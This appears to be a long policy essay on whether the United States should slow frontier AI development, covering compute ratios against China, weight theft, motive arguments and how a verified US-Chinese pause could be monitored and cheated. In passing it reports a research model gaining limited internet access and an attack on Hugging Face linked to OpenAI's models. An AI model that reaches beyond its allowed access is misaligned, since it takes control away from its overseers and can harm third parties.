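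The figure of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with an American lead of only a few months. A country whose research was 1.9 times as fast as its rival's would gain almost 11 months every year. The advantage may be new, because AI systems have only recently become useful researchers, and Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI improves. Or China may keep closing the gap by copying. In that case, faster American research won't lengthen the lead much, but slower American research would leave China with less to copy.

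Parrack's argument about deployment does not depend on the 1.9 figure. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, as workers in its economy or as defenders against cyberattacks. He calculates that the ratio could rise to about 17. If China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, and the United States uses the same amount out of its nine units, then the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5. This assumes that the United States as a whole uses only as much computing power for research as China does. If four American companies each used that much, the ratio would still be 14.

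Having nine times as many AI workers would be a large advantage in most kinds of work, but it might matter much less if a slightly better model could break into systems that any number of slightly worse models could not protect.

That uncertainty is part of a wider problem with the word "lead". Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". Like Katzke and Futerman, he questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

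### How the lead could disappear

The best reply to Parrack is that the American advantage may be less secure than it appears from the ratios. He considers three ways the advantage could fail: China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, export controls might break down during a slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident and be unable to recover it.

Pooling is a serious threat because the American advantage is much smaller for a single laboratory than for the country. If the largest Chinese laboratory has less than about 29% of China's AI computing power, a project that pooled all of China's would have more than the largest American laboratory. If the Chinese laboratory has 20%, for example, the pooled project would have about 1.4 times as much computing power as the largest American laboratory and, by the square-root rule, would do research about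 1.2 times as fast. But this danger exists even without a slowdown. The remedy would be for American companies to pool their own resources, or at least share safety work. Either would require the same government permission that Amodei wants for pacing.

If export controls failed and China's computing power doubled relative to America's, the leading American laboratory's advantage in computing power would fall to 1.75 times, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Pacing is therefore safer when the controls hold, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports to strengthen them. Anthropic has argued that the main task is to avoid squandering the lead in computing power. Someone who wants to race because of China should want these controls at least as much as someone who wants to slow down, so a government that loosens them while refusing to slow down needs a reason other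 than China.

Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model without the cost of building it. Parrack says the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. China can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

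Parrack treats theft as a reason for pacing, since a slower pace gives laboratories time to improve their security. Racing doesn't prevent theft, and it means thieves get a better model. But theft also adds a risk to pacing. Suppose the United States slows to China's speed to preserve a four-month lead, and Chinese spies then steal its best model. If American laboratories notice at once, return to full speed and really are 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, they need about four and a half months to recover the lead. If China has also doubled its relative computing power, they need about a year.

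The danger of that year depends on whether a short lead can become decisive, which might happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The advantage in computing power that Parrack describes would help the United States there too, since self-improving AI needs chips. But that advantage would not be very reassuring if the United States noticed the theft only after several months.

China would also find it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. A follower can copy its way to the leader's newest model, but then has to find further improvements itself. The American hydrogen bomb tests showed Soviet physicists that a better design existed, and a leader that slows down gives away fewer such hints. The table above does not account for this, so it probably overstates how soon China would overtake a country that had stopped.

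### What OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the same weeks it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the research group Epoch AI found that it roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This counts against the claim that any delay in the race is fatal.

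This result refutes only the most extreme version of the lead argument. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eleven days of progress is about 0.4 points, while the record had just risen from 169 to 174. Nobody could detect such a small loss by comparing two models' scores. OpenAI's researchers could also plan and analyze while training was stopped, and GPT-6.2 may have been largely complete by then. Above all, OpenAI's nearest competitors were American, so the episode provides no evidence about competition with China.

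Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be no slower overall. That is plausible for a mild slowdown. A laboratory that works 10% more slowly loses a little over a month each year, about as much time as it might lose to one bad incident. At half speed it loses six months a year, and would have to avoid many incidents to make up for it.

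Anthropic has since begun a somewhat longer test. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, not because of an incident. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch AI's trend, though, six weeks correspond to only about 1.6 points, so even this delay may be hard to see in the results.

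### Who may propose a slowdown

Trump also attacked Amodei personally, saying that he was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Calling the concerns self-serving is the motive argument, which is easy to make against a company that is ahead, because limits on everyone's speed might help it stay ahead. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and boasting of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars.

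A company that is behind is just as easy to accuse of self-interest. Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded xAI the same year, so a critic could say he wanted the leaders to stop while he caught up. Outside the industry, a slowdown could bring more money to safety researchers and more power to regulators. Coxon seems to have expected the charge, because he wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". He had just given up his job at one of them, but anyone determined to find a motive could still say he wanted attention.

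Someone who accepts every accusation of this kind rules out all possible proposers without looking at any proposal. They would also have to distrust most opponents of a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to race, and its chief executive sat beside Trump at the signing of the accord. Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy.

Motive is still relevant when we have to take a proposer's word for something. A selfish motive can make someone's testimony worthless, but rarely turns it into evidence for the opposite. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that AI development is dangerously fast, and that a company has a 60% chance of asking for a slowdown if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The company's request should then raise our estimate to about 33%. If the company stood to gain so much that it had a 60% chance of asking either way, our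 estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the company would be more likely to ask when there was no danger.

Testimony also matters less when other people can check the facts. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models, so nobody needs to trust Amodei or Altman to believe it happened. Their private estimates of how soon AI will improve itself deserve more suspicion, because outsiders can't easily reproduce them and both companies gain when investors think their technology is powerful.

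When a company helps write the rules, critics can also reasonably examine its motives and ask which rules would favor it. Amodei's support for export controls would hurt his Chinese competitors, and large companies can bear the cost of audits more easily than small ones. But the waiting period that Anthropic adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier, and such a law would restrain the leader more than its competitors. Anyone who thinks Anthropic only wants to protect its position has to explain why it would choose that rule.

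A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements, but they can be hard to interpret. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and the company went public in November. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it may have given up little by waiting. Anthropic's training delay did not alarm its shareholders either. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. He also notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

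That gap could show that Amodei doesn't mean what he proposes, but someone in a coordination game would also do a little alone and offer to do much more if everyone else did. Congress could tell these explanations apart by offering a binding rule of 60 to 90 days for all companies and seeing whether Anthropic still supports it. Until Congress does something like that, the motive argument can't settle the matter. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

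Karpf himself does not use Amodei's motives to argue against slowing down. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concludes that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He objects to Amodei's comparison between METR and bank supervisors because supervisors can count on the government to impose serious penalties, and METR can't. Because he distrusts the companies, he wants someone else to impose stronger rules on them. Trump's allies called the companies self-serving but then backed an accord that leaves the companies to police themselves.

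## A joint US-Chinese pause: is agreement impossible or untried?

When Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because China would catch up, he was objecting to a unilateral slowdown, which few advocates of a pause have proposed. Scott Alexander had satirized this kind of reply in March in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Astral Codex Ten. In his imaginary dialogue, a supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that both can check and enforce, and an opponent replies that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse to sign, that it would cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI. Any of these would be a serious objection, but the opponent only repeats that a unilateral pause is foolish. The argument is self-sealing because the opponent repeats it no matter what the supporter adds to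 the proposal.

Someone could defend the opponent with the infeasibility argument that China would never accept a mutual pause, or never keep to one, so only a unilateral pause is possible. That argument needs evidence about inspections and about China, which the opponent never gives.

### Who wants to stop alone

Alexander quotes several advocates to show that they want mutual restraint. The activist group PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Even they want enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that no country loses by agreeing, rather than one country stopping and falling behind. David Krueger, the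 keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

Alexander challenges anyone who thinks that advocates want a unilateral pause to name an advocate who does. Eli Lifland, who co-authored a detailed plan for a US-Chinese agreement, comes closest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious, but he would resume if the talks failed. Some Democrats in Congress support a moratorium on data centers, which would also restrain only the United States.

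The public may be less careful about the distinction than the activists. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The essay is for people who want a slowdown for reasons such as protecting jobs, and it explains why a slowdown by one country doesn't work. A politician who warns such voters about China is making a fair point, but the warning doesn't answer PauseAI or Krueger, who already agree with it.

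### Why inspections can make both sides less safe

Arms control would let rivals keep the same balance of power for less money, yet they rarely agree to it. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this can't be the whole answer, because a country that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would learn much more than whether the country is cheating.

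In one model of arms control, one country might secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but if they learn too much, their government would do better to exploit it, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access avoids both problems. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was cheating, the two countries in this model would always reach a deal, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive advantage. The enormous stakes of AI therefore don't rule out an agreement by themselves.

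Iraq shows how a government's resistance to inspections can be misread as a sign of cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, which we now know it had suspended by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that had concealed the programs also protected him. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. So he obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide. American intelligence agencies attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment. This was very close to a self-sealing argument, and it contributed to the war of 2003. China could also have security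 reasons for keeping Americans out of its data centers, so a refusal would be only weak evidence that it means to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Checking those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain was afraid they would discover how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

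But governments can sometimes find a less revealing way to inspect. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, with inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round of talks, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant. They also designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked. The Soviet leadership decided that its own military had exaggerated the risks, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. A sceptic in 1983 could have cited the failed talks and CIA warnings as evidence that agreement was impossible, and the treaty would have proved them wrong within four years.

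Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Dual Use Deception* and are pessimistic. They studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerge when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is also widespread in both armies and businesses. Drones and cyberweapons fall in this "dead zone", and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to as well. They suggest limiting how countries use AI instead of what they build, but admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be little use against loss of control, which people could no longer correct.

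The first difficulty Coe and Vaynman raise matters less for a pause than for an agreement on military AI. If nobody may train a stronger model for any purpose, inspectors don't have to work out which models are for military use. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, and their spies could probably have checked such a ban. But it would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and trucks. A pause would also be easier to check, but while it lasted, civilians would lose some of the benefits of stronger models. The second difficulty remains, since an inspector in a data center might steal a model's weights or learn what the army uses the model for.

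### Two plans and what they would check

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, published Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040* website describes a world that makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", an echo of nuclear deterrence.

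Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure training runs in arithmetic operations and count chips in units of the H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The table compares the two plans. Its description of Plan A's inspections is based on the economist Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

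| | Plan A | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | As soon as governments are willing, possibly for decades |
| Limit on training | No models beyond the level of top human experts during the pause | None above 10²⁴ operations, and official approval above 10²² |
| Chips | Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers | Governments find existing chips, track new ones and allow at most 16 H100s or the equivalent together outside monitored sites |
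| Research | Open for others to see | Bans on work that leads towards superintelligence, which officials check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander calls the deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat if the locations of all the chips were known. He isn't a neutral judge, since he says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into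 the plan. The day after the launch, Larsen wrote in *Plan A* (2026) that much work remained on whether the plan is feasible.

The treaty's research ban is its most intrusive part, but without it the limits on chips would soon become ineffective. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two years of continuous work to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After one year of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight months, and no inspector would have the right to look at them. The draft therefore calls for monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

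They acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead and could help authoritarian governments, and that its inspections might leak sensitive information. They also say that an American pause alone would gain only about six months, and that an agreement without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

### How long could a pause hold?

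Gan asks whether a country would have enough time to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause like the one in Plan A. He starts with a leader that stops and a follower, six months behind, that doesn't. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let *a* be the speed of its own research, *G* the gap in capability, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. If *a* stays constant, the catch-up time is

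*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

The follower slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. If copying provides about 80% of its progress at the start, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying must contribute for both to hold, so the 12 months is an assumption of the model, not a result.

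During a mutual pause, the gap between the leader and the follower stays the same, but the time available to respond to a cheater shrinks. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey, and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that is still pausing after 12 months. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

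Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his worked example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country starts racing again and the cheater's payoff falls to 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection within the response window reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from the agreement. At his assumed price, this budget is enough as long as the window is at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9 of the pause.

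| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | month 31.8 or later |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | it cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its own program | 8.9 | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 | month 10.9 |
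| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 | it cannot start |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. That month does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and the figure for the burden of monitoring is also invented. He chose the game's risks of catastrophe too, and the results change completely when he replaces them with those from his own simulation. In that simulation, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather do nothing than join the race, so the threat of a race would not deter cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1, after safety research has made racing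 less deadly, and ends at month 10.4. In another version, with much lower risks, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

Even in the main example, deterrence is weaker than most governments would like. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have about a 68% chance of getting away with it. If both countries spent as much as they were willing to, they would have about a 49% chance of catching a country that cheated from the first day, so a president who insisted on 90% would refuse to sign.

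Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman think the money is usually trivial and the lost secrets are what matter. Adding the loss of secrets to his model would make agreement harder. In his example, cooperation can't start once monitoring costs 74% more than he assumes, so the loss wouldn't have to be enormous to prevent cooperation.

Gan's model also weakens one reassurance about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox's report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That may be right while the declared projects are advancing, but a full pause stops them. In the model, a follower overtakes a halted leader within a year. It copies some of its research, and 1.7% of the leader's computing power would be enough for the research it does itself. Protecting the most advanced models from theft may therefore do as much to protect a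 pause as finding the last hidden chips.

But Gan assumes the cheater can use its growing stock of chips in secret. If every new chip went into a monitored building, a cheater would have to rely on old or smuggled ones, and the window would shrink much more slowly. Limits on chip production would have a similar effect. Plan A's five-year pause looks hopeless if the limit is 18.9 months, but much less so if its inspectors can account for the new chips.

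### Pause first or legislate first

Lifland published his call for a pause on December 1, 2026, in reply to an essay Amodei had posted the day before. Amodei still wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and in a footnote he praises a new hotline for AI incidents. But he spends most of the essay on American legislation. Lifland takes this to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he acknowledges Amodei never says so.

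Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the United States might gain much of that time on its own, since in Gan's example a follower that keeps going needs a year to catch up. Lifland expects the work to take many years. No American lead is that long, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

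He also thinks Amodei's measures would gain too little time. His group estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. It puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, a figure he considers slightly too low.

A pause meant as a signal would sacrifice much of the American lead, because copying is fastest when the gap is widest. In the simple version of Gan's formula, a leader loses about 41% of its lead in capability by stopping for three months and about 69% by stopping for six. The pause might also persuade no one. Many Soviet officials thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick, and Chinese officials could think the same about idle American data centers. The signal would be more convincing if the United States invited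 Chinese experts to check that training had stopped, though it would then have to accept some of the risks of inspection before China did.

Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and even then as slowly as possible without losing to China. A government that followed his advice would need a deadline and an agreed sign of failure, such as six months without a Chinese counteroffer. Otherwise supporters could always say the talks needed more time, and opponents could say on the first day that China had already decided to race.

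### What China has said and what the summits produced

Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (Collins, 2026). But Beijing was reacting to Amodei's September essay, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat an offer with the same terms for both sides.

Alexander's imaginary supporter thinks China has a stronger reason than the United States to pause because China is losing the race. Krueger says that China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating AI. But a country that is behind may want to catch up before it agrees to pause. Vaynman and Volpe noted in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States.

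China would therefore probably ask for a share of the American lead in return for a pause. Plan A offers one by letting companies everywhere catch up. Gan's results suggest that this would make the agreement more fragile, because near equals have less time to respond to cheating. In his example, when both countries have the same capability and computing power, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive. It can't start if a lead of six months would be decisive. So the concession most likely to get China to negotiate would require much better inspections.

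The two governments began talking about AI in 2026. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

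The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed.

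None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets anyone inspect a data center. A hotline is still useful, and the staged plan that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with confidence-building measures. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either leader offered the other a verified pause, so we can't conclude from the summits that China would refuse one.

### Breaking the loop

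A government that thinks agreement is impossible has little reason to fund ways to check compliance with one. Officials can then say, correctly, that nobody has a proven way to check a pause, and conclude that agreement is impossible. Acting on this belief therefore helps preserve the evidence for it. A working inspection system would refute the belief, so it is not strictly self-sealing, but the people best able to build that system see no point in doing so.

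Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Proving that a country has no secret project elsewhere is harder. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), discusses that problem and the risk that verification would expose secrets, but argues that verification may be workable. Devices that would let a chip report its own location or use are at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues warn that owners could get around them if nobody knew where the chips were.

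Preparing to verify an agreement could be worthwhile even for a government that doubts it will ever sign one. Suppose verification equipment adds 0.5% to the cost of new data centers, and officials give an agreement only a 5% chance. The equipment is worth buying if an agreement would be worth more than 10% of what the data centers cost. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe should value an agreement at well above that.

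Governments can also escape the loop by accident. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without permission. The United States would have wanted those satellites even without a treaty, and it has equally good reasons to want to know where China's AI chips are.

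Better inspections may not be enough, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is about nuclear weapons, argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to discuss how to enforce one. If leaders on either side just want to win, cheaper sensors won't change their minds. But their reluctance may depend partly on what they think inspectors could detect, as Soviet leaders' reluctance did in the 1980s.

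The United States could test the technical half of the infeasibility argument without China's help. It could ask one team to hide a large training run in a monitored data center and another to find it. If the first team could regularly keep the run hidden for longer than the response window, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now. If the inspectors usually found it but had to see model weights or military work to do so, the problem would be the one Coe and Vaynman describe, and engineers would know what to work on.

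Testing the political half requires an offer, such as a proposal that each country let inspectors into one civilian data center for a month. A refusal would be ambiguous, as Iraq's was, so the United States could then propose less revealing versions, such as neutral inspectors or a sensor that showed only whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. If China rejected all of them while the United States was willing to accept the same terms, the most likely explanation would be that China didn't want a pause. The United States might also find that it couldn't accept its own terms, as happened with its first missile proposal.

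Advocates of an agreement should also accept that some evidence would prove them wrong. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work if governments adopted it soon, but they admit that chips could spread and algorithms could improve until dangerous training no longer needed a large data center. If a few dozen chips in an ordinary office were enough, inspectors could no longer verify a pause by counting chips and would have to search every office that might hold them.
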